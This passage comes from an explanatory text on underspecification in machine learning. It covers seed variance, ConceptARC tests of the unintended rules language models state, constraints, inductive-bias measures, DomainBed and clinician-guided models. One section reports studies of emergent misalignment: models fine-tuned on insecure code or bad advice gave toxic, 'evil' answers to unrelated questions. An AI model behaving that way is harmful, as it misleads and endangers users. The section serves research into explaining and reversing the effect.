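|---|---|---|
| Two networks of the same design, one trained on labels and one on captions (Doshi and colleagues) | 76.4% and 75.0% correct on ImageNet | 23.6% and 77.8% of rearranged pairs correct |
| ResNet-50 with ordinary training and with gradually improving images (Lu and colleagues) | 63.0% and 65.0% correct on ordinary photographs | Shape chosen in 34% and 70% of conflicts |
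| ResNet-50 with basic and with modern training (Burgert and colleagues) | 95.4% and 93.1% correct on clear photographs | 28% and 62% of accuracy kept with 36 shuffled pieces |
| One network adjusted five times with different random seeds (Shamsi and colleagues) | Final entropy between 0.241 and 0.249 | 32.9% to 45.1% correct |

In the first three rows, developers changed something about the training, so some difference between the models is unsurprising. But someone who saw only the scores in the middle column would have little reason to expect such large differences. The modern training in the third row may also have included altered images that resemble the shuffled ones, which would give that network an advantage on this test.

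In the last row, only the *random seed* changed, which is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the starting setting or the order of the examples. The five runs minimised entropy almost equally well, but their accuracy differed by up to 12 percentage points. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy. However, entropy measures confidence and requires no labels, so it is a much weaker check than accuracy on held-out data.

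R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. The copies did about equally well on held-out sentences from the same source as the training data, but their performance varied widely on sentences designed to test whether they relied on shared words instead of sentence structure.

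In medical imaging, seeds affect performance even on held-out data from the usual source. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) collected estimates from studies that had trained the same model several times. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.002 to 0.024, on scales where 1 is perfect. It was about 0.01 for outlining brain tumours and 0.024 for detecting cancer in lymph nodes from 2D images. Averaging the predictions of several models reduced the lymph node figure to 0.005.

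These numbers are small, but they matter when researchers compare methods. If the standard deviation is 0.01 and the scores are roughly normally distributed, two runs of the same method will differ by more than 0.01 about half the time. Sanchez and colleagues calculate that a published improvement of one percentage point is then likely to be false, however large the test set is, because testing on more patients reduces the uncertainty about each trained model but doesn't show how another run would score.

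The estimates come from datasets with at most a few hundred test cases, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger ones. The estimates also do not measure the spread at a new hospital or with a different scanner, where underspecification would matter most. The spread there could be small or large even if the standard deviation on the usual test is 0.01.

Comparing several runs can reveal some of the inputs for which the training data do not determine the answer, but runs can also agree on a completion nobody intended. When Lu and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 from three seeds, it favoured texture throughout training. Runs of the linear model with features (1, 10) also agree. If both weights start anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, shape alone gets a score between −0.10 and 0.12 after training. Every run relies almost entirely on colour because every run uses the same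 units.

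## Which rule does a language model take from examples?

An image classifier learns a rule by changing its parameters. A large language model can also learn a rule from a few examples in its prompt, the text it receives from the user, while its parameters stay fixed. Researchers can ask the model to state the rule, which makes it easier to tell whether a correct answer came from the rule people intended.

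### Puzzles built around a concept

ARC's coloured-grid puzzles suit this purpose because each has an official rule. François Chollet published them in 2019 and wanted them to require only knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early: how to divide a scene into objects, how to count and compare small quantities, and simple geometry such as symmetry and containment.

Solving one ARC puzzle doesn't show that the solver has grasped the concept behind it, since another rule may have given the same grid. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, therefore wrote ten easier puzzles for each of 16 concepts. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape, and in another, only the lines with the same orientation. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both parts if they are identical and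 only the left part otherwise. Each of the 160 puzzles has three test inputs, for 480 in total.

Moskvichev and colleagues wrote the puzzles using their own intuitions about which concepts people share, so the intended completion is the one they had in mind. Their intuitions seem to have been good. They tested 415 people, who had three attempts at each input, and the average success rate on each concept was between 83% and 97%. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, scored between 3% and 33%.

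### Correct grids and unintended rules

By 2025, models were good enough at these puzzles for researchers to study how they got their correct answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on all 480 inputs. The models received each grid as a table of digits from 0 to 9, one for each of the ten colours, and had to return the output grid and the rule. The researchers compared the models' answers with people's unpublished answers from the 2023 study, in which people saw the grids as pictures.

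The researchers graded a rule as *correct-intended* if it captured the concept behind the puzzle. A *correct-unintended* rule fits all the demonstrations (the worked pairs of grids) but relies on something other than that concept. An *incorrect* rule fails on at least one demonstration. The table gives the results for first attempts, with the models allowed to run Python code. The last four columns are shares of the correct grids only.

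| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did, but it gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids. The figure was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. An incorrect rule can still give a correct grid by luck. In one puzzle, the only plausible answers were a line along the top and a line down the right-hand side, so a solver guessing between them would be right about half the time.

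The human figure is less certain than the others because nearly a fifth of the rules people gave for correct grids were unclear or missing. Excluding those rules raises the figure from 7% to 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, which seems unlikely, the figure would be 26%, about the same as for o3. The 2023 study did not collect rules for wrong grids, so nobody knows how often people found the intended rule but made a mistake applying it.

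Grading the rules also took judgement. Four graders independently classified 192 of them, and pairs of graders agreed about 85% of the time on average (0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model may state one rule and use another, so the researchers checked whether each grid followed from its stated rule. In over 90% of cases it did, including when the grid was wrong.

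o3 also gave an unintended rule that fitted every demonstration for 52% of the grids it got wrong. Combined with the table, this means that it gave roughly 137 such rules over the 480 inputs. About 76 of them led to the official grid and 61 to a different one, whereas its roughly 275 intended rules led to the official grid 96% of the time. An unintended rule that fits the demonstrations therefore often fails on the next input, even in puzzles that most people find easy.

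### Sorting shapes by their colour codes

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two.

Both rules can fit the same demonstration. Suppose it has three objects of equal size, coloured blue (code 1), green (code 3) and red (code 2) from top to bottom. The intended rule removes blue and red because they are at the top and bottom, and Gemini's rule removes them because they have the lowest codes. If the next grid has blue, red and green from top to bottom, the intended rule leaves red but Gemini's leaves green. On the actual test input, Gemini's grid was wrong.

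The digits were only meant to name the colours, and someone looking at a picture has no reason to think that blue comes before red. Like the choice of units in a linear model, the choice of digits affected the completion even though nobody meant it as information about the task.

Such coincidences are common when there are only a few demonstrations. Suppose each one contains an ordinary colour and a special colour, with codes chosen at random. With two demonstrations, there is a 50% chance that the special colour has the higher code in both or the lower code in both, so that some rule about the order of the codes fits. With three demonstrations, the chance is still 25%. In one puzzle where the special colour had the higher code in both demonstrations, o3 gave a rule about "the largest non-zero colour".

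An unintended rule can sometimes give the right answer on the test inputs too. In one puzzle, the task was to identify the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude instead picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains it. That rule fits the demonstrations and gives the right answer for every test input, so the researchers could detect it only by reading what Claude wrote.

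One objection is that people saw pictures and had no digits to sort. The researchers concede that people who saw the digits might have used some of the same shortcuts, which nobody has tested. They reply that others had cited high scores on the digit version as evidence of human-like abstraction, and that the unintended rules undermine that conclusion. This is a good reply to those claims, but part of the difference between people and models may still come from the format.

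The researchers also ran a small test of how much the digits matter. They replaced each digit with an arbitrary symbol, such as a question mark for 1, in the public evaluation puzzles of the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. A later model, GPT-5.2, scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. The intended rules are about colours and shapes, so changing the digits should not affect a solver that uses those rules. However, the symbols may be harder for the model to process, perhaps because it has seen far fewer grids written that way.

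A model can follow different rules when given the same prompt again, because it chooses its words partly at random. When the researchers ran each of the three original models three times on 48 inputs, the overall shares of intended and unintended rules hardly changed between runs, but only 54 to 56% of the inputs got the same grade all three times.

### Pictures instead of digits

When the input was a picture, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. o3 produced the correct grid for 29% of inputs and stated the intended rule for 40%. The corresponding figures were 6% and 24% for Gemini, and 7% and 14% for Claude. Many of the failures came from misreading the picture, such as getting the grid's size wrong or placing an object one cell off. Grid scores therefore overstated how often the models found the intended rule from digits and understated it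 from pictures.

### Using the same rule in several ways

Those models date from 2025, and newer ones have come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether the newer models can also use the rules they find for other purposes. Besides producing the usual output grid, each model had to do five things for each of 400 puzzles:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
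- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got 84 to 89% of the output grids right, while Kimi K2.5 got 63% and MiniMax M2.5 got 73%. The models passed all five extra tests on a much smaller share of puzzles, between 21% and 58% depending on the model.

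Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. The actual rates were higher than such calculations predict, because the models tended to pass or fail tests on the same puzzle together. Nobody has measured how many people would pass all five, so the results don't show that the models fall short of people.

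Beger and colleagues also looked at puzzles for which a model had written a correct program. When the model then made a mistake on another test, its answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time, which they take as evidence that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. The 21% is less informative than it seems, since an answer that breaks the official rule will nearly always disagree with a program that follows it. The more important finding is that the models made these mistakes at all. Each test began in a fresh conversation, so a model could write down the intended rule in one and fail to use it in the next.

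In some of the answers that agreed with the program but still counted as wrong, the model may have consistently followed a different rule. A program counted as correct if it passed the puzzle's demonstrations and test inputs, so it could still differ from the official rule on other inputs.

Even the people who build these tests sometimes extend the same puzzle differently. In one puzzle, every grid is three cells wide, with one grey cell in each row, and the position of the grey cell determines the row's new colour. One published generator of further examples keeps the grids at that size. Another also makes wider grids, divides each row into three regions, and chooses the colour by the region that contains the differently coloured cell. Both generators fit the demonstrations. Beger and colleagues used the first kind because a solver has little reason to infer the second rule. On examples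 from the broader generators, only about 3% of the programs written by models were correct. A score can therefore depend heavily on whose extension of the examples counts as the intended one.

The models had probably seen many of the 400 puzzles in training, so the researchers also wrote 50 new ones. No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of the new puzzles. Among the wrong grids, the models most often accepted those made by people, between 47% and 71% of the time. Some of those grids may follow another rule that also fits the demonstrations, in which case accepting them was wrong only under the official rule.

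### More test inputs for each rule

Another way to find out which rule a model is using is to test it on more inputs. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote software that generates puzzles for the 16 concepts of ConceptARC. Each puzzle is a small program that lays out a scene, selects some objects and does something to them, such as recolouring every object inside a box. The program can produce as many examples as needed. They made 1,600 puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs.

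Of the eight models tested, all with openly available parameters, Qwen3.5-27B did best, solving 63% of the test inputs. It solved at least one of the ten inputs for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%.

If each answer had an independent 63% chance of being right, the model would get all ten inputs right on only about 1% of puzzles, so it evidently had a reliable rule for some puzzles and not for others. The puzzles it solved only partly are harder to interpret, because the model may have used a rule that agrees with the official one on some inputs, or it may have used the official rule and made slips. Even a solver that applies the official rule correctly 95% of the time will get all ten inputs right on only 60% of puzzles.

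More demonstrations can help distinguish the official rule from rival rules. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the three demonstrations of every puzzle, and it got all ten test inputs right for 2% of the puzzles. After training on 24 examples of each puzzle, it did so for 58%. This network learned by changing its parameters, so the result doesn't show that a language model would gain as much from a longer prompt.

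The researchers also examined the numbers that Qwen3.5-27B computes internally while it reads a puzzle. They measured how often a puzzle's numbers were more similar to those of a puzzle with the same operation, such as recolouring or removing objects, than to those of a puzzle with a different operation. Near the middle of the network, this happened 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. When they compared puzzles by concept instead, such as "inside and outside", the figure was only 64%. The model seems to group puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by the concepts people used to organise the collection. But the researchers have not shown that the model relies on this grouping when it answers.

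People also find it hard to make puzzles with only one sensible rule. When the researchers checked the generated puzzles by hand, they found and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent examples or an ambiguous rule. A model whose answer to such a puzzle differs from the official one has not necessarily made a mistake, whether or not it noticed the ambiguity.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

*Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, changing its parameters. The examples usually cover a narrow range of prompts, but the new parameters also affect the model's answers to every other prompt.

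In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models learned to write insecure code but also began to give toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in programming. This spread of harmful behaviour from a narrow set of examples is now called *emergent misalignment*.

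Betley's team also ran controls and did not see the effect after fine-tuning on secure code or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The answers in the second control still contained insecure code, but the reason for it was different, so the completion must depend on how the prompts and answers fit together.

The original examples fit at least two rules, to write insecure code when someone asks for code or to harm the user whenever possible. They contain only programming requests, so they do not distinguish between the two. If the user wants insecure code for teaching, the examples also fit a third rule, to give people what they ask for. The model already followed that rule before fine-tuning, which may be why its behaviour elsewhere did not change.

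The broad completion is somewhat plausible as a prediction. Someone who learned that a contractor hid flaws in the locks he fitted would probably stop trusting his advice about other things too. But developers who fine-tune a model on a narrow task normally want its other behaviour to stay the same, and the examples do not specify this.

Later researchers produced the same kind of spread with other data, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Even unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for "out-of-tune recorder solos", were enough. In each case, the model learned to give the kind of answer the examples contained, but it applied what it had learned surprisingly widely.

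### Why narrow training spreads

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others have studied why this happens. They argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

A linear model gives some idea of why a narrow rule might be harder to learn. Each prompt has two features. The first is 1 for every prompt, and the second is 1 for medical questions and 0 for unrelated ones. The output is how harmful the answer is. If all the training examples are medical questions with harmful answers, they all have the features (1, 1) and the target 1.

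The narrow rule is the setting (0, 1), which gives harmful answers only to medical questions. The fully general rule is (1, 0). Both fit the data, but gradient descent from zero stops at (0.5, 0.5), as it did with shape and colour. An unrelated prompt then scores 0.5, and a partly medical prompt with features (1, 0.5) scores 0.75. If the data also includes one unrelated prompt with a harmless answer (features (1, 0), target 0), only the narrow rule fits.

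Li and colleagues found a similar gradual decline in real language models, which are far more complicated. They fine-tuned six open models on four harmful datasets, in twelve combinations, and tested them on 822 prompts from a public chatbot site. For each prompt, they took the internal numbers that the model computed before fine-tuning and measured how far they were from the average for the training prompts. Another language model then scored how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were.

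The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answers tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and score was −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), compared with −0.07 for the original models. This suggests that researchers can partly predict where the behaviour will spread before fine-tuning.

The correlation of −0.73 is probably somewhat overstated, because it comes from whichever layer of each network gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same pattern. The language model's scores are also rough. They had a correlation of only 0.60 with the researchers' scores on 200 answers scored by hand. And in the three datasets of bad advice, though not for insecure code, prompts that allow many different answers tended to be closer to the training data. Such prompts may leave more room for a harmful answer, which could explain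 part of the correlation.

The format of the examples also had a large effect. Li and colleagues wrote the same content either as advice or as code. For instance, a question about taste in music became a request to write a function that returns the model's favourite kind of music. Models trained on the code versions gave fewer harmful answers to general questions, with an average drop of 52.5%. General questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks, so the drop fits the idea that the behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training examples.

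Other researchers explain the spread by saying that the model takes on an evil persona. Some of them cite a pattern of internal activity that different misaligned models share and that researchers can remove to make the models behave better. Li's team found that the pattern in models trained on medical advice was similar to the pattern in models trained on financial advice (0.77, where 1 means identical) but not to the one in models trained on insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code pattern from a model trained on medical advice made its behaviour worse. So a single internal change does not seem to explain all the cases.

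They also compared fine-tuned models with ordinary models instructed to be evil. The instructed models were about equally evil at every distance from the training data, which the researchers take as evidence against the persona explanation. However, they had chosen the 822 prompts by keeping those to which a model with evil instructions gave clearly evil answers. Other instructed models are therefore likely to score highly on all of them, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it appears.

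### Reversing the effect

If a few examples can make a model harmful in many situations, a few good examples might reverse it. Rao, Gong and colleagues tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) on one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. During training, they repeatedly asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and counted the answers that were coherent but harmful.

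The first round reproduced emergent misalignment, though the model's answers to harmful requests changed little. In the second round, the misalignment dropped sharply after only about 40 safe examples. In the third round, the risky advice no longer had much effect, as if the safe examples had made the model resistant to it.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the model's apparent immunity to being misaligned by the risky advice disappeared. Answer length had evidently affected what the model learned, although nobody had intended it to.

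## Can designers build the intended completion in?

Answer length accidentally affected what Rao's model learned, but designers can also add biases on purpose. A *constraint* is a restriction or penalty that biases a learner towards some completions over others. It can rule completions out or only make them less likely.

### What the constraints do

In the modulo-19 task, 19^16 functions fit the observations f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The bluntest way to narrow these down is through the model's *architecture*, the fixed structure that determines which functions its parameters can express. A model of the form a₁x + a₀ can express only straight lines, and f(x) = x is the only line that fits the observations.

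A *symmetry* constraint fixes how the output changes when the input changes in a certain way. Suppose the designer requires f(−x) = −f(x). The observations satisfy this, because −8 is the same as 11 modulo 19. The output at 4 now determines the output at 15, and f(0) must be 0, because no other value equals its own negative modulo 19. The fourteen inputs still undetermined form seven pairs, each with 19 options. That leaves 19⁷ functions, about 894 million, all with f(0) = 0. If the designer had required f(−x) = f(x) instead, no function would fit the observations, because f(8) and f(11) would have to be equal.

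A *monotonic* constraint requires that, as the input rises, the output either never falls or never rises. If we treat the outputs as ordinary numbers, 84,084,000 functions that never fall fit the observations. In all of them f(0) is between 0 and 4, and in exactly half of them it is 0.

*Penalties on the weights* leave every completion possible but change which one the learner reaches. When a linear model has one training example, with shape and colour features (1, 1) and target 1, gradient descent from zero gives the weights (0.5, 0.5). A penalty of w₁² + 9w₂² changes this to (0.9, 0.1), so an object with only the shape scores 0.9. But a designer would choose the factor 9 only after deciding that shape should matter more than colour.

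Designers can achieve the same thing by adding *altered copies* of the examples (data augmentation). If we copy the example, remove its colour and keep its target, the data also contain (1, 0) with target 1, and only the weights (1, 0) fit both. For photographs, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used random crops, mirror images, random colour changes and a 10% chance of turning the picture grey. With each alteration, the designer assumes that the label should stay the same.

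The last kind of constraint is to train across several *environments*, meaning different sources of examples for the same task, and to prefer rules that work equally well in all of them. Suppose the shape of a part gives the right label 75% of the time at each of two factories, while its colour gives the right label 90% of the time at one and 70% at the other. In the pooled data colour is right 80% of the time, so a learner limited to one feature would use colour. A method that keeps only relationships of constant strength would use shape, and would do far better at a third factory where colour is right 10% of the time. But if colour had been right 80% of the time at both of the original factories, the method would not have ruled it out.

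### Constraints that suit one dataset and fail on another

Cells under a microscope have no right way up, so a designer can reasonably require a classifier to give a cell image the same label at every rotation. With handwritten digits, the same requirement makes the classifier confuse 6 with 9. If all ten digits are equally common and every 9 looks exactly like an upside-down 6, the classifier will be wrong at least 10% of the time, however much data it has. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt that any features identify every digit regardless of rotation. Smaller rotations are less of a problem. In their test, which rotated digits by at most 75 degrees, a classifier with ordinary training labelled about 98% of them correctly.

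Whether a program can ignore colour also depends on its task. One that recognises cars can, because a red car and a blue car are both cars, but one that grades tomatoes can't, because a ripe tomato and an unripe one may differ in little else.

These conflicts also show up in measured accuracy. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's larger study of the same title (2021), adding altered copies raised a network's accuracy from 83.2% to 85.5% on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The same alterations lowered accuracy from 67.7% to 66.5% on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects.

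A preference for low-degree polynomials recovers f(x) = x from three observations, but Ebtekar and colleagues call it "disastrous" for the rule that rounds down to the nearest ten. At 4, 8 and 11 that rule gives 0, 0 and 10. No straight line fits these values, and the only quadratic that does is (10/21)(x−4)(x−8). It gives about 15.2 at x = 0, where the rule gives 0, and it is wrong at all sixteen unseen inputs.

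Designers can reduce this risk by ruling out as few functions as possible, as Wilson and Izmailov recommend, because a model that cannot represent the true function will converge to a wrong one as data accumulate. For monthly airline passenger numbers, they would rather use a polynomial with powers up to 10,000 and a careful prior than a straight line or a cubic. Enough labelled 6s and 9s in the training data would also override a mild preference for rotation invariance. But where the data contain nothing relevant, the preference still determines the answer, so it needs to be correct.

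The designer therefore has to know something about the intended completion before choosing a constraint, which is easier than knowing all of it. Someone who couldn't write down what a cancerous cell looks like may still be certain that rotating the slide doesn't change whether a cell is cancerous.

### Measuring inductive bias in bits

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, propose a measure of how much a designer has to supply. It starts from a *base*, a probability distribution over a broad set of models. The inductive bias a task requires is

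I = −log₂ P(error on new inputs ≤ ε, given that the model fits the training data),

where ε is the highest acceptable error. If half of the fitting models generalise, the task requires one bit, and if one in a thousand does, it requires about ten.

In the modulo-19 task with a uniform base, f(x) = x is one of 19^16 functions that fit the data, so singling it out takes 16 × log₂ 19, or about 68 bits. If we accept at most one mistake on the sixteen unseen inputs, 289 functions are good enough and this falls to about 60 bits.

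The number of bits needed depends heavily on the base. If the base contains only rules with powers up to x³, nineteen of them fit and about 4 bits are enough. If it contains only straight lines, no bits are needed. If it contains only rules of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, it excludes f(x) = x, so no amount of information would single out that rule and the measure is infinite.

We can also use the measure to compare constraints. Relative to the uniform base, restricting the model to powers up to x³ supplies about 64 of the 68 bits, requiring that the output never fall supplies about 42, and requiring f(−x) = −f(x) supplies about 38. But a constraint that supplies more bits can be less useful for a particular question. If someone wants to know f(0), the symmetry determines it, whereas the restriction to low powers leaves all nineteen values possible. Nor can we use the measure to choose which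 completion to aim for, since singling out any other fitting function would take the same 68 bits.

For real tasks, Boopathy's team first calculated rough upper bounds, using a base of nearly all functions that don't fluctuate too rapidly. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) then made direct estimates with two narrower bases, one of smooth functions from a kernel model and the other of ordinary trained neural networks. The table gives the results in bits.

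| Task | Very broad base, upper bound (2023) | Kernel base (2024) | Neural-network base (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 4 × 10⁹ | 29 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 38 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327 |
| Unfamiliar characters, one example of each (Omniglot) | 2 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,926 |

The upper bound for ImageNet was about 10⁴¹ bits. No computer could store that much, so designers clearly never wrote it down. The measure counts how much a constraint excludes, and a short instruction such as "use a neural network" can exclude a great deal. That instruction reduces the requirement for handwritten digits from 2,568 bits to 38, but it helps much less with Omniglot. Boopathy and colleagues explain that an ordinary network has no built-in constraint that its answer should relate to the new character as the given labels relate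 to the example characters.

The 2024 figures are less exact than they look. Few or none of the sampled models reached the required error, so the researchers fitted a curve to the errors they observed and used it to estimate the probability of a much lower error. A figure of 2,568 bits means a probability of one in 2^2568, and an estimate that far from the observed errors depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The order of the tasks is more believable because it is the same for all three bases.

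In the 2023 calculations, increasing ImageNet's training data by many orders of magnitude barely changed the scale of the inductive bias required. The researchers explain that without a strong inductive bias, each example gives information only about nearby inputs. In the extreme case, the modulo-19 task with a uniform base, each new observation removes only the roughly 4 bits for its own output.

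### Testing methods that use several environments

By 2020, researchers had published many methods for training across environments but had tested them in different ways. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test called DomainBed to compare these methods with ordinary training, which pools the environments and minimises the error. The published version covers fourteen algorithms, including ordinary training, and seven image datasets. In each run, the two researchers trained on all but one environment and tested on the one left out.

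Every method has settings that developers must choose, such as the strength of a penalty. They normally try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data, but here they aren't supposed to have data from the environment that matters. One option is to use held-out data from the training environments, which assumes that the new environment will be similar. Another is to leave out each training environment in turn, which assumes that the new one will differ from them in roughly the way they differ from each other. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried choosing the settings with data from the test environment. They don't consider this a valid comparison, but it shows how well the methods could do with better settings.

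When the researchers chose settings using held-out data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 66.6% correct. The best specialised method, CORAL, which makes the statistics of a network's internal features similar across environments, averaged 67.5%. The paper claims that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point, however the researchers chose the settings. But in its own results, CORAL was 1.8 points ahead (65.0% to 63.2%) when they chose settings by leaving out each training environment in turn. They found none of the improvements statistically significant.

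The choice of settings mattered most for a set of coloured digits in which the relationship between colour and label changes between environments. With settings chosen from the training environments, invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding relationships that hold in every environment, reached 52.0% accuracy, and ordinary training reached 51.5%. With settings chosen from the test environment, they reached 67.7% and 57.8%. So the method could find a better completion, but only when its settings were chosen using data that the designer was not supposed to have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and that every such rule relies on an assumption nobody can test in advance.

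Later work has mostly agreed with this diagnosis. *Finding Lost Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes DomainBed's erratic scores to how far each method trades fit for lower complexity, and considers the choice of settings at least as important as the method. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) notes that most of the methods beat ordinary training on toy problems such as the coloured digits, and lists four ways they can fail on other problems, including not fitting the training data. In 2026, *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* was still comparing ways to pick the best of 51 saved versions of a network without using data from the new environment.

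*Moment Alignment* (2025) objects that choosing settings with data from the new environment is the more realistic test, because practitioners would rarely deploy a model without first trying it on at least some of that data. That argument is reasonable for a hospital that can label a few hundred of its own scans. But part of the information about the right completion then comes from those scans instead of from the constraint.

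In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, the closest recent successor to DomainBed, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on video, sound and other combined signals. They concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ordinary training. That is true for judging sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%, but it understates the gains in diagnosing motor faults, where a method called MOOSA scored 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%. The rankings also changed with the task. A method called MBCD was the best at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, 5 points ahead of ordinary training, but came last at diagnosing motor faults. Even MOOSA scored far below the 99.9% of a model trained on the motor conditions used for testing, so none of these methods came close to replacing the missing data.

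### Clinicians' expectations as constraints

The environment methods are designed to infer from the data which relationships to keep. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, asked clinicians instead. They trained models on the records of 85,432 patients to predict whether patients would be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. Five clinicians answered a survey about how each feature should affect survival if everything else stayed the same. The researchers used the majority answers and a discussion with their main clinical collaborator to choose nine features, including age and tumour stage, for which a higher value should never increase predicted survival.

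Without these constraints, a model trained on 68,345 patients predicted survival that rose and fell irregularly as tumour stage increased, including at stages with plenty of data. The constraints removed the irregularities. Both models scored 0.77 on a standard measure of accuracy, the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, so this is a practical example of underspecification.

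The researchers then varied the amount of training data. The constraints improved accuracy only with 100 or 200 patients. With more patients, the two models were equally accurate, and the difference between their predictions shrank but levelled off above zero. Reversing the constraints, so that a higher stage could never lower predicted survival, reduced accuracy at every size they tried. The data were therefore compatible with both the clinicians' version and the irregular one, though not with every constraint.

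Equal accuracy also means the study cannot show that the clinicians were right about the irregularities. Some may be noise, while others could reflect real patterns in which patients received which treatment. If the standard is what clinicians would accept, though, the constrained model should be better by construction.

A second experiment tested this less directly. Six clinicians compared the two kinds of model on 216 patients, using charts of the five features that most affected each prediction. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They were somewhat more likely to choose it when the two explanations differed more, which the researchers present as first evidence that clinicians can tell the models apart. This evidence is weak because only one clinician judged each patient's charts, and the charts did not show how predictions changed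 with tumour stage. Clinicians can be sure of a general rule and still not recognise from individual cases which model follows it.

### More data instead of more structure

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks designers should mostly stop building in their own ideas. In a 2019 essay that Ebtekar and colleagues quote, he argues that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". One of his examples is computer vision, where networks with little built-in structure beyond convolution greatly outperformed systems based on hand-designed features. Ebtekar and colleagues add that models with even less built-in structure have since largely replaced convolutional networks.

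Some of the results above support Sutton. In DomainBed, replacing a small network with a larger one of the same type raised accuracy by 3.7 points, more than CORAL or the altered copies did. (The altered copies added only 0.5 points, but both networks had already been trained on such copies.) In the prostate study, the clinicians' knowledge improved accuracy only when there were very few patients. Sutton's argument is therefore strong for tasks with plenty of data from the same source as the inputs the model will receive in use.

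More data help choose between candidate completions only if some of the examples distinguish between them. If a linear model sees a million examples with features (1, 1) and target 1, gradient descent from zero still stops at weights (0.5, 0.5), just as it does after one example. Similarly, if shape and colour never conflict in the training data, more examples from the same source will not settle which one should determine the label. If they conflict in 1% of cases, a thousand examples will contain about ten conflicts and a million about ten thousand, which is plenty to learn from.

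Designers can then look for a different source of data, or make examples in which shape and colour conflict and have people label them. Labelling new examples also adds data, so it need not conflict with Sutton's view. But someone has to realise that the two features could conflict, and decide which one should determine the label.

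## Can the intended completion be learned from people or from other datasets?

A designer who can't say in general which features should matter may still have many similar tasks that are already solved. A learner can learn an inductive bias from those tasks, much as Wilson's team estimated a kernel from people's extrapolations. The general method is *meta-learning*, which trains a network on many whole tasks so that it learns how to complete new ones.

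### Training on tasks

In each round of training, a program samples a task, such as a function, and gives the network a few inputs with their outputs. The network predicts the outputs for other inputs of the same task, and the program scores these predictions against the true outputs. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly better. After many rounds, the parameters stay fixed, and the network receives the examples of a new task as part of its input, like a language model with examples in its prompt.

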